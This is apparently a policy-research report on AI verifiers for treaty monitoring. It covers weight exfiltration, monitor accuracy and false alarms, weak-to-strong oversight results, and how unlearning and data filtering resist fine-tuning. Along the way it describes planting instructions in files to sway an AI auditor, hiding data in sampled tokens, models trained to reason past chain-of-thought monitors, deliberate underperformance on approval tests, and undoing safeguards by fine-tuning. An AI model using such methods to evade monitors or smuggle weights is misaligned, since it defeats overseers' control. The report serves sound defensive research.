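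The tests also provide little evidence about security. Rowstron's processor had no suitable protected area, so he emulated one, and the model did its reasoning on Google's servers. A small model could run inside the protected area, but he considers leading models significantly better at the work. Using a remote model keeps its weights away from the owner of the files, but the model's provider then sees some of the files' contents.

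Rowstron also notes that attackers can sometimes learn what a protected area is doing from its timing or power use, and that the owner can plant text in its files telling the auditor to give a favourable answer. He does not think he can prevent such planting without making the audits worse, and relies on the signed record to preserve the planted text as evidence. That evidence might deter a company that fears a court case, but it is a weak deterrent between states, because a cheating state would keep the files and be the only one able to decrypt the log.

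### How much a verdict gives away

The campaign that Anthropic blames on Alibaba collected 28.8 million answers. If each were 1,000 tokens long, at about four bytes a token, the text would total 115 gigabytes. At 2 bits each, the same number of answers would total 7.2 megabytes, one 16,000th as much.

Real verdicts would carry even less information, because most of them would be the same. If a verifier passes 99 per cent of records and flags the rest, the average information in a verdict is

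−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits,

and 28.8 million verdicts contain about 0.3 megabytes. Nobody could teach a model programming or chemistry with that.

Short answers might still be enough to teach a model what the verifier flags. Each verdict labels a record as a pass or a failure, and the monitored state has the records. With thousands of labelled examples, it could train a rough imitation of the verifier and test violations on it. Short answers therefore protect a verifier's general ability better than they prevent evasion. However, the monitored state would have few examples of failures, which are the most useful, because it learns about a failure only when the verifier accuses it. If the inspecting state chooses which records to check, as in Cankaya's design, the monitored state also cannot pick the records whose verdicts would teach it most.

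The drawback of a bare verdict is that it gives an accused state nothing to contest. If the verifier made the same kind of mistake as Rowstron's auditor did about the home-made cryptography, the accused state would receive only the word "false". It would not know what the verifier had supposedly found, so its denial would sound the same as a guilty state's.

Rowstron deals with this through the encrypted log, which the owner can decrypt and show to a court. In a treaty, though, the owner is the monitored state, which may have the strongest motive to copy the verifier. After every audit, the log would give that state written reasoning, the most valuable material for distillation. The owner also sees which files the auditor requests. The tests averaged about 600 requests per audit, enough to show a cheating state where the auditor tends to look.

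The states could instead release the reasoning only when the verifier reports a violation. A hundred disputes a year at 2,000 tokens each would total 200,000 tokens, less than a megabyte of text, compared with 28.8 billion tokens in the Alibaba example. Pointing to the hashes of suspicious records, as Cankaya suggests, would reveal even less, and the accused state could look up the records and explain them. Neither solution works if the verifier raises so many false alarms that disputes become routine. Contesting a verdict is easier when the weights are public, because the accused state can rerun the check itself.

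### Smuggling the weights out

A thief who controls the verifier's server can copy the weights themselves and send them out over the network link. The time this takes depends on the model's size and the link's speed. The table assumes one byte per weight, half the usual size, because a thief would probably compress the model.

| Weights | At 1 megabit a second | At 1 kilobit a second |
|---|---|---|
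| 1 trillion | 93 days | 250 years |
| 100 billion | 9 days | 25 years |
| 10 billion | 22 hours | 2.5 years |

If the verifier is 8 points ahead of public models on Epoch AI's index and public models keep improving at the recent rate, a thief who needs 93 days to receive the weights would miss about 73 per cent of the total gain in general ability. If a treaty slowed public models to 5 points a year, the thief would miss only about 29 per cent, so the link would need to be slower. At a kilobit a second, sending a trillion weights would take longer than the weights would remain useful.

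A weaker verifier is worth less, but it usually has fewer weights, so it is quicker to steal over the network. Limiting the link to a megabit a second would hardly protect a model with 10 billion weights.

A verifier can work over a very slow link. If it checked a million records a day and returned a 32-byte hash for each, it would need to send about 3 kilobits a second. A commercial server needs a much faster link because customers are waiting for its answers, and AI companies' data centres often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day.

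For servers that have to produce long answers, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect data hidden in those answers. A language model calculates how probable each possible next token is and then draws one at random. The randomness comes from a number called a seed, so a second server with the same model and seed should draw the same tokens. Hiding data means changing some of the tokens, and rerunning a random sample of answers can expose the changes.

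Honest reruns also differ occasionally, mainly because chips round numbers slightly differently each time. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely an honest server is to produce each token, and flag the unlikely ones. To avoid being flagged, a thief has to hide data in the few tokens where honest runs might also differ.

The tests used four public models with 3 to 30 billion weights and 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic for hidden data without being detected, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. A one-terabyte model that would otherwise take about a day to smuggle out would take an estimated 200 days or more. At their recent rate of progress, public models would close an 8-point lead slightly sooner than that. If they gained only 5 points a year, the thief would still get about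 43 per cent of the total benefit of the lead.

The false-alarm rate is less certain. Rinberg and colleagues give it as 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another, a big difference for a server that produces billions of tokens. They also leave the operator to decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, set the method to sound an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category, and it flagged nearly all honest traffic. Their own detector, which gathers evidence over many answers, raised no false alarms in the tests but missed some slow leaks. They conclude that leaks this slow may delay the theft of a whole model long enough to matter, but could still reveal small secrets. For a verifier, those might include the wording of its instructions.

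### What a slow link cannot stop

Rinberg and colleagues exclude attacks in which a thief physically steals the hardware, uploads the weights from a developer's laptop, or reads signals such as timing or power use. They also assume that the logs are accurate and that the thief has not compromised the checking server. That server needs its own copy of the weights, which also has to be guarded.

These exclusions matter more for a shared verifier than for a commercial model. An insider could copy a trillion weights to a drive in minutes and carry them out, however slow the network link, and the known leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model came from people with legitimate access. If the verifier is in the monitored state's data centre, that state could also open the machines, or copy the weights when the inspecting state delivers a new version, unless encryption and tamper protection hold. A slow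 link protects the weights better in a building controlled by the inspecting state or a neutral host, where a remote thief has no other way to get them out.

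## How capable a verifier must be to check a stronger model

A verifier that scores 13 points below the leading model on Epoch AI's index would have little general ability worth stealing, wherever its hardware is located. But it is only an option if it can still do its job, which may include checking the output of the world's best model.

Nobody has published a test of a weak verifier on treaty evidence. In the closest experiments, weaker models look for mistakes, hidden flaws or misconduct in stronger models' work.

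### The case for a strong verifier

A verifier must understand the subject to make checks that call for judgement. If the monitored state used an approved model to help an unapproved group make a chemical weapon, it would probably not name the weapon in its requests. It might ask about storing an industrial chemical and, a week later, about spraying equipment. A chemist who saw both requests might become suspicious, but a model that knows little chemistry would treat them as ordinary.

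A weak verifier may also be unable to understand the work of a much stronger model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every task has a floor, a level of general ability below which a player's improvement does not raise its performance, as a toddler loses every game of chess. If the verifier is below the floor for a task, its verdicts contain no information, and running it on more records does not help. The floor may also rise over time if future models reason with methods that no older model has seen, although this is still speculation.

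A checker that cannot follow a record has to guess. If it passes whatever it does not understand, the monitored state can cheat freely. If it flags such records, honest states face repeated false accusations. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes as an example of what happens when governments escalate on ambiguous technical signs.

The monitored state can also use its best model to prepare the evidence, so a weak verifier might have to detect deception by a more capable model. If all this is right, the verifier has to be about as capable as the model it checks. An inspecting state would then have to put a model nearly as capable as its best in its rival's building, which is the worst case for theft.

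### The case that checking is easier than doing

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check and perhaps an hour to solve. A treaty verifier's job is usually even easier because it doesn't have to decide whether the work is correct, since a clumsy attempt at a forbidden weapon breaks the rules as much as a competent one. Someone who couldn't design a bomb can often tell that a document is about designing bombs.

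The verifier also has more time than the model it checks. Cankaya notes that the auditing environment does not have to serve customers quickly, so the verifier could use far more computation to check a record than the original model used to produce it.

A weaker model can also catch some misconduct by reading a stronger model's written reasoning, because spotting an admission takes little expertise. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that models that exploit flaws in their training, manipulate data or fall for planted instructions often say so explicitly in their reasoning. Citing experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025), it suggests that reading this reasoning could catch more misconduct than monitoring a model's actions alone. But Baker and colleagues also found that a model trained against such a monitor learned to reason in ways that escaped it. A monitored state that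 had stolen the verifier could train its model in this way.

A verifier misses much of the evidence if it reads only a model's answers and not its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models misleading hints. A monitor that read only the final answers would have missed 55.4 per cent of the cases in which the model's reasoning admitted the hint's influence. In 11.8 per cent of cases the text never acknowledged the hint, so no verifier, however capable, could have found an admission there.

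### What happens as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues measured how the chance of catching a stronger model changes with the gap in ability. They had language models play four games, each between a guard and an opponent that tries to defeat it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.

- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge that cannot see the source text picks the winner.

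- In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a flaw in a program so that it still passes its tests, and the guard inspects the code.

- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates and decides who won.

They rated each model's skill in each role with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A guard rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

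1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

so a guard whose rating in the game is 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time. They then related these scores to general ability, for which they used the ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. It was 51.7 per cent in Debate, where a judge guessing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time. These estimates already account for the use of intermediate models, where a weak model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the strongest.

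The estimate for code seems inconsistent with the games themselves, in which even the strongest opponents won little more than half the time against the weakest guards. It probably comes from extending the fitted lines beyond the models that Engels and colleagues tested. They found that once a hidden flaw worked, more capable opponents were no better at concealing it. Their results come from early-2025 models that were prompted to play a role. Chatbot Arena ratings also do not convert neatly into Epoch AI's index, so we cannot tell from these results whether a 13-point gap is too large.

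In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 very hard physics questions in numbered steps. Physicists and AI models then looked for the first false step in each of the 237 solutions, with the lead author settling disagreements, and found errors in 107. Eight monitor models read the solutions without seeing the right answers and flagged any they thought contained an error.

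| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 62.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 26.4% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 45.7% | 59.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 16.3% | 63.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% | 84.4% |

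Balanced accuracy is the average of two numbers, the share of flawed solutions that the monitor flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Guessing gives 50 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged nearly every solution, so it caught nearly every flawed one.

Two of the eight monitors did well: Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written a third of the solutions, and Fable 5, which is newer than the models it checked. The other six ranged from useless to mediocre. Kimi K3 might have done better if Yeadon and colleagues hadn't limited its reasoning to save money. Still, this is the clearest sign so far that a checker much weaker than the model it checks struggles to follow that model's arguments.

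Finding a false step in advanced physics is probably harder than most treaty checks. When the physicists and the AI models independently labelled the same solutions, they disagreed about a fifth of the time on whether a solution contained any error. But the errors were honest mistakes, whereas a monitored state would try to hide its violations.

### When ability matters less

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine monitors on a simpler job, deciding whether a personal detail an assistant told a user had leaked from another customer's records. Xu found no clear link between a monitor's ability and its success.

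Xu starts from a limit on what any monitor can do with a single record. Its balanced accuracy cannot exceed

½ + ½ × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different honest and violating records look. It is 0 if the two have exactly the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.5, a perfect monitor would reach 75 per cent. At 0, the cleverest model in the world can only guess.

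In the easiest version of the test, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, while the nine language models averaged 60.9 per cent. When Xu told the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, their average in that comparison rose from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4, but nine is too few to detect anything but a large effect of ability.

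Yeadon's monitors had to follow an argument, while Xu's only had to make a comparison that someone could spell out. A weak verifier may therefore do well on checks that the states can reduce to explicit instructions, though writing those instructions would be much of the work of designing the treaty.

Some violations can be detected only by comparing two runs. For example, a model may deliberately do badly in its approval tests. In Xu's leak test, models that had to imagine a second run scored 50.4 per cent, about the same as chance. When they had a real second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two, they scored 90.0 per cent. The auditing environment could supply the second run, because it already reruns the monitored state's models.

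### More checks in place of a better checker

A verifier that misses most violations can still catch a state that commits many. If it recognises each violating record with probability q and sees n of them, the sampling formula gives its chance of catching at least one as

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose a verifier has a probability q of catching each violating record, independently of the others. If q is 5 per cent, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one of 100 violating records. If q is 1 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent. Even the 9.4 per cent success rate from Wargames would give a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts.

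If a share p of all records breaks the rules and the verifier recognises a violation with probability q, each random check catches one with probability p × q, and a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one takes about 3/(p × q) checks. If 1 per cent of records are violations, that is 6,000 checks for a verifier that recognises one violation in twenty and 30,000 for one that recognises one in a hundred. Cankaya's example of a large data centre has 200,000 chips and serves about 17 billion requests a day, so 30,000 checks would cover one request in 570,000. Checking so few requests takes little computation, so running more checks can make up for a lot of weakness in the verifier.

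The formula assumes that misses are independent, which they often aren't. An average q of 5 per cent could mean that the verifier has a 5 per cent chance of catching each violation, or that it always catches one kind in twenty and never catches the rest. If a state commits 100 violations, all of one kind chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is 99.4 per cent in the first case and 5 per cent in the second. Whenever q varies between kinds of violation, the true chance is lower than the formula gives for the average. A state that has tested a stolen copy would choose a kind that the verifier tends to miss.

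Running the same model again on the same record adds almost nothing, because it will mostly give the same verdict. A different model might help, but models tend to miss the same problems. Xu had two leading models review an early version of the leak test, and both judged all 40 of its topics sound. A simple statistical test revealed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. The flaw invalidated three of Xu's findings.

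### False alarms

The usual objection to inspector agents is that they will accuse too many innocent parties. Each extra check makes this worse by adding another chance of a false alarm.

The figures from Yeadon and colleagues are for errors in physics, not treaty violations, so they give only a rough sense of the problem. Suppose a verifier as good as Fable 5 checks 10,000 records a day and one in a thousand breaks the rules. Each day it would catch 7 of the 10 violations and raise 390 false alarms, so about 98 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Its false-alarm rate would have to be about 14,000 times lower to produce no more than ten false alarms a year. Kimi K3 would catch 4 violations and raise about 1,000 false alarms a day.

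A strong verifier is much better than a weak one here, but it is still far from reliable enough to justify an accusation on its own. Cankaya asks for a low false-positive rate without giving a figure, and nobody seems to have measured one for any treaty check. The closest evidence of the risk is Rowstron's auditor, which gave unstable answers to the harder questions.

One response is to run fewer checks. With Fable 5's figures, detecting a 1 per cent violation rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 410 checks and produces about 16 false alarms. In general, the number of false alarms is about 3f/(p × q), where f is the false-alarm rate, p is the violation rate and q is the share of violations the verifier catches. For a given violation rate, the number therefore depends on the ratio of f to q. Kimi K3 would raise 77 false alarms, nearly as few as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 68, although its balanced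 accuracy is 15 points lower. It misses more violations but raises fewer false alarms per check. DeepSeek V4 Flash would raise 280. A state that wants a weak verifier should therefore choose one with a low false-alarm rate and make up for its misses with more checks.

Several models could also examine each flagged record inside the auditing environment, which would report a violation only if they all agreed. If three verifiers like Fable 5 made independent mistakes, the 390 false alarms a day would fall to fewer than one, and the verifiers would still catch about 4 of the 10 violations. In practice their mistakes would overlap, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller. Cankaya's design would also have to change, because it currently starts an investigation whenever clusters disagree.

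The states could also track the total number of flags instead of individual ones. With a verifier like Fable 5, an honest state's records would produce about 390 flags per 10,000 checks, give or take 20. If 1 per cent of the records broke the rules, there would be about 70 more flags, well outside the normal variation. With Kimi K3's figures, the same violations would add about 30 flags to 1,010, no more than the normal variation, and it would take about 14 times as many checks to detect them as clearly. This method needs a reliable estimate of the normal rate, but a monitored state could inflate that estimate by feeding the verifier odd but innocent records in the first months.

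A verifier's accuracy also depends on how its question is worded. When Xu told monitors to compare only the requested field between two runs, they flagged 0.9 per cent of clean traffic but missed 98.6 per cent of the leaks that appeared elsewhere in the response. When Xu told them to flag any difference, they caught 90.4 per cent of those leaks but also flagged 75.7 per cent of clean traffic. Xu proves that no choice of fields avoids this trade-off. If a response has 100 places where a leak might appear, all equally likely, and each varies innocently 10 per cent of the time, the best possible rule of this kind reaches only about 52 per cent balanced accuracy. Even a strong verifier would therefore fail if a treaty required it to flag anything that looks suspicious.

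Some false alarms will remain whatever the rate. Cankaya proposes testing to learn which faults are typical. Cankaya also proposes that the two states follow agreed steps after an alarm, each disclosing a little more, until both know whether the cause was malice or error. Anthropic offers a commercial precedent for keeping such a system separate from punishment. Its Clio tool summarises how customers use Claude and catches coordinated misuse, but the company deliberately did not connect it to automatic enforcement.

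False alarms also threaten the monitored state's secrets. Cankaya points out that a fault triggered on purpose can leak one bit of information to the inspecting state, and wants an agreed limit on the number of faults. If the verifier is weak and noisy, the inspecting state can hide many deliberate faults among the accidental ones, and every investigation gives its experts another look at the monitored state's records. The monitored state therefore also has reason to prefer a good verifier.

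### Checking old records with a better model

How soon a newer verifier could usefully recheck old records depends on the pace of progress. If the leading model gains 15 points a year and the verifier stays 13 points behind, the verifier reaches the level of today's leader in a little over ten months. The inspecting state could then use a verifier as capable as today's best model to recheck a record that model produced. The later verifier could also clear records that an earlier one had wrongly flagged, although the accused state might remain under suspicion for most of a year. If a treaty slowed progress to 5 points a year, the wait would be 2.6 years.

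Storage looks affordable for a data centre with 200,000 AI chips. At 2,048 tokens a request and four bytes a token, 17 billion requests a day amount to about 139 terabytes, or 51,000 terabytes a year, which would fill about 2,500 large hard drives. Training data would add much more.

To save space, the inspecting state could draw its sample immediately and let the monitored state delete everything else. However, the monitored state would then know which of its violations could never be detected and which a better verifier might later find, and it could plan its exit from the treaty accordingly.

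Rechecking works best as a deterrent against a state that expects to stay in the treaty. It does little against a state that needs only a few months' head start, because the discovery would come too late. It also cannot find evidence that the records never contained. Since models' final answers leave out so much, the records should let the verifier recover the reasoning. Rerunning the declared model on the same inputs should reproduce that reasoning, even if it was never sent over the network.

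### Making the monitored state show its work

Another way to use a weak verifier is to put the burden of proof on the monitored state. The state would have to supply evidence the verifier can follow, just as a taxpayer has to produce receipts. If the verifier could not follow a record, the state would have to explain it, and too many unexplained records would count as a breach.

Cankaya's proposed rule on legible reasoning is similar. The model must be unable to do the task without writing out its reasoning, and that reasoning must reflect its goals and actions accurately enough for human supervisors to follow in near real time. States could instead require reasoning that the verifier can follow, which would make unreadable work a violation rather than a technical problem. The drawback is that honest developers could not use more efficient ways of reasoning that a weak model cannot read.

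Whether such help benefits a weak checker depends on whether the help is correct. Yeadon and colleagues gave their monitors the correct answer to each physics question and labelled it as certain. Qwen3-32B then flagged 96.2 per cent of the solutions with wrong final answers, nearly as many as Fable 5, which flagged 98.8 per cent. Most of the gain came from comparing each solution's answer with the one supplied, and the monitors got no better at finding errors in solutions whose final answers were correct.

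The researchers then gave the monitors the solution's own wrong answer in place of the correct one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flag rate fell from 84.1 per cent with no answer to 26.8 per cent, and Fable 5's fell from 83.3 to 19.2 per cent. Across the seven monitors in this test, more than half of the errors that a monitor had located exactly on its own now went unflagged. So the stronger monitors were no safer from a false certificate than the weaker ones. A monitored state that vouches for its own records could supply this kind of certificate.

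Earlier experiments with human judges found the same weakness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a judge hears either a single adviser, who must argue for the wrong answer half the time, or two advisers arguing opposite sides. Judges were less accurate with the single adviser, often because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A monitored state that explains its own records acts as a single adviser with an interest in the verdict.

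Adding an opponent would help, but the opponent would have to be a capable model with access to the secret records, so its weights would need guarding too. How much debate helps a weak judge is also uncertain. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that Kenton and colleagues found settings where weak models judge strong ones effectively and others where they fail. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

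The inspecting state should therefore accept only evidence it can check without trusting the explanation, such as an index to records whose hashes it already holds, or a second run of the model. It should also write the verifier's instructions itself. Xu's monitors improved because they were told what to look for, and whoever gives such instructions can also direct a verifier away from the evidence.

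### Which checks a weak verifier could do

The table sorts the judgement checks by the capability they probably need. The ratings are estimates because they are based on the experiments above, none of which used treaty evidence.

| Check | Capability needed | Nearest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open use for a forbidden purpose | Low | Decades of content moderation, which Cankaya cites | False-alarm rate on ordinary traffic |
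| Two runs of a model that should match | Low, with explicit instructions | Xu: 90.0% with a real second run | Tests with a model that hides its abilities |
| Covert influence campaign | Medium, across many records | Anthropic's Clio | Detection when a state splits the work between accounts |
| Kind of data used in training | Medium | None found | Almost everything |
| Disguised help with weapons | High | Yeadon and colleagues, on physics | Any test with a known gap in ability |
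| Hidden flaws in code | High | Engels and colleagues, on short programs | Tests on large programs |
| Approval of a new model | Depends more on the tests than on the verifier | Yeadon and colleagues found faulty answers in 16 of 99 exam questions | Reliable tests for dangerous abilities |

A verifier much less capable than the leading model may be enough to catch open violations, and states could start there. Approving new models is difficult because it depends on tests that may be inadequate, and a stronger verifier would not fix a bad test. Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the science of testing models was still in its early stages and that many important properties might remain out of reach.

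The hardest case is disguised help with weapons, because the state chooses how the evidence looks. A weak verifier would probably miss it, and a strong one might too if each record looks innocent on its own. People may be a better source than records here, because an engineer who knows what a project is for doesn't have to infer it from the requests. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are likely to be effective.

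## Making a verifier narrower or weaker, and what a thief can restore

An inspecting state may want to catch disguised help with weapons without putting its best model in a rival's building. It could try narrowing the verifier, which means leaving out or removing abilities the verifier does not need.

Making a verifier narrower or weaker lowers its value to a thief, but how much depends on what the thief can restore. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on texts about whatever is missing. Engineers judge how thoroughly an ability has been removed by how much fine-tuning it takes to restore it.

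A thief could also fine-tune a public model on the same texts. If a verifier contains no chemistry and is otherwise no better than the best public models, a thief who wants a chemistry model would do better to start with a public one. The possibility of restoring an ability makes a verifier more worth stealing only if the verifier is a better starting point than a public model. It can be better because the ability is still hidden in its weights, or because it is more capable in general and so learns more from the same texts.

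### Abilities that stay hidden in the weights

The easiest way to narrow a model is to train it to refuse. A developer can also lock an ability so that the model uses it only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Both methods leave the ability in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes the view that safety training is only a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Thousands of public models already circulate with their refusals removed, and locks are probably no harder to break. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few examples brought out hidden abilities.

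Unlearning goes further by training the model to do badly on a chosen subject. A standard method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal signals in a random direction on texts about that subject and keeps them close to the original on other texts. Afterwards the model answers questions on the subject as if it had never encountered the topic.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that no longer shows an ability has actually lost it. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost the same, as close a match as any unlearning method could be expected to achieve. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the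 bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained an untrained network to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. A thief could therefore restore a removed ability much more easily in one model than in another that behaves almost the same.

Several teams have tried to make unlearning survive fine-tuning. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal signals on the forbidden subject. According to O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning consistently undoes such safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer, where a step is one update of the weights from a small batch of text. In their own tests, fine-tuning undid circuit breaking even when the text was unrelated Wikipedia articles, so an attacker would not need any forbidden material. They did not test TAR, a tamper-resistance method, because it is delicate and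 takes a lot of computing power. Earlier tests had also found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

### Leaving the subject out of the training data

If a model never learns an ability, a thief has no suppressed ability to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. In their two-stage filter, a keyword list cleared about 92 per cent of the documents and a small classifier checked the rest. The stricter of their two versions skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list had flagged.

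They then tested the models on harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge. On the harder version of the test, which gives no list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

To simulate a thief's attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. But the attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 an hour per chip, and the researchers concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run many more. They expect the text to be the bottleneck. The papers and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and real weapons documents would be harder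 to find.

That obstacle would be more likely to stop a criminal group than to stop a state, which can draw on the records of its own laboratories. Filtering out weapons knowledge therefore does more to limit the harm if a thief sells or leaks the verifier than to discourage the monitored state from stealing it.

Filtering whole documents also lets stray passages through. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from occasional French phrases in English documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. In the most effective version, a placeholder replaces each medical token, and the model is not trained to predict the placeholder. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained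 with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical documents, a fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker must train the model on before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. The RMU models were also trained on the filtered text.

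| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU after training | Suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made the attack 20 times as long as filtering alone did, and it reduced the model's general performance only slightly. Its advantage grew with the size of the model. But the attack still took only 2.09 million tokens, which is about 340 biology papers at the average length of those O'Brien and colleagues used (about 6,200 tokens). Undoing document filtering took about 16 papers.

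These figures are hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. A model gets better at predicting the next word of a medical paper once it has learned the vocabulary and style, but it needs facts to answer hard questions. The models in *DETER* were also small, and an unfiltered model of that size contains little medical knowledge, so a filtered one has little to recover. Neither experiment shows how much fine-tuning a thief would need to restore a verifier a hundred times larger. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their original training.

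Glarou and Jaggi also found that a model can look far more ignorant than it is. The algorithm that updates the weights keeps running statistics on its earlier updates. When ordinary training and suppression shared these statistics, the smallest model's error on medical text rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when they were separate. Nearly all of the extra error disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the attacker needed about as many tokens to restore the knowledge in either case. An inspecting state therefore could not learn what a thief could restore by asking the verifier questions, and would have to attack a copy of it.

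### Copying the wanted abilities into a fresh network

A state that already has a capable model may not want to train another from scratch on filtered data. The Korean experiment suggests that it could more cheaply make the existing model unlearn the forbidden subject, then distil the result into an untrained network. The new network learns only to imitate the old one's behaviour, so it doesn't acquire the abilities that unlearning hid.

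Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, on languages and on arithmetic. In arithmetic, they wanted to keep addition and subtraction but remove multiplication and division. Some of the distilled models relearned the forbidden skill almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, but the result depended on the unlearning method. After RMU, the original model solved only 62 per cent of the additions and subtractions and still solved 6.8 per cent of the multiplications and divisions. Another method trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on the forbidden subject. After that method, the original model solved 80 per cent of the additions and subtractions and 1.3 per cent of the multiplications and divisions, and distillation from it worked better.

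Because distilling into an untrained network is expensive, they also developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it. The damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β is the scale of the noise and α sets how much damage to do. At α = 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the network starts from scratch. Distillation from the undamaged model then repairs the damage. More damage makes the removal more robust but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as perfect filtering for 60 to 80 per cent of the computation, and the researchers had to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

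The results were weaker on a more realistic task, removing weapons-related knowledge from Google's Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. UNDO made the knowledge harder to restore, but the model scored 4.88 per cent lower on a broad exam, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too briefly, using text equal to 0.015 per cent of its original training data. A leading company could afford a longer repair, and many companies already distil their large models into smaller ones to cut running costs, so unlearning first would add little expense.

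### Smaller models and specialists

The simplest way to weaken a verifier is to use a smaller model. This reduces all of its abilities and leaves no suppressed ones for a thief to restore. The thief could train the small model further, but would get better results by training a public one. The drawback is that the small model is also worse at checking.

A specialist loses less of its checking ability. A large model labels examples, and a small one learns to reproduce the labels without learning to write or plan. Rathi and Radford built their token filter this way. They used the internal signals of a model with nine billion weights to mark which tokens were medical, then trained a classifier with 224 million weights, about 40 times smaller, on 8.2 million of the labeled tokens. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on educational web pages, while ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model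 with 395 million weights, reached 0.812. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of medical tokens a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are right.

Specialists are also fast. O'Brien and colleagues trained a version of ModernBERT-large on 198,184 labelled documents and used it as the second stage of their filter. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. If it covered only the 550 billion tokens of training text, each chip handled about 4.6 billion tokens a day, or more than two million requests of 2,048 tokens. Cankaya expects a treaty system to screen about that volume. But much of the speed came from the filter's first stage, a keyword list that a cheating state could avoid triggering.

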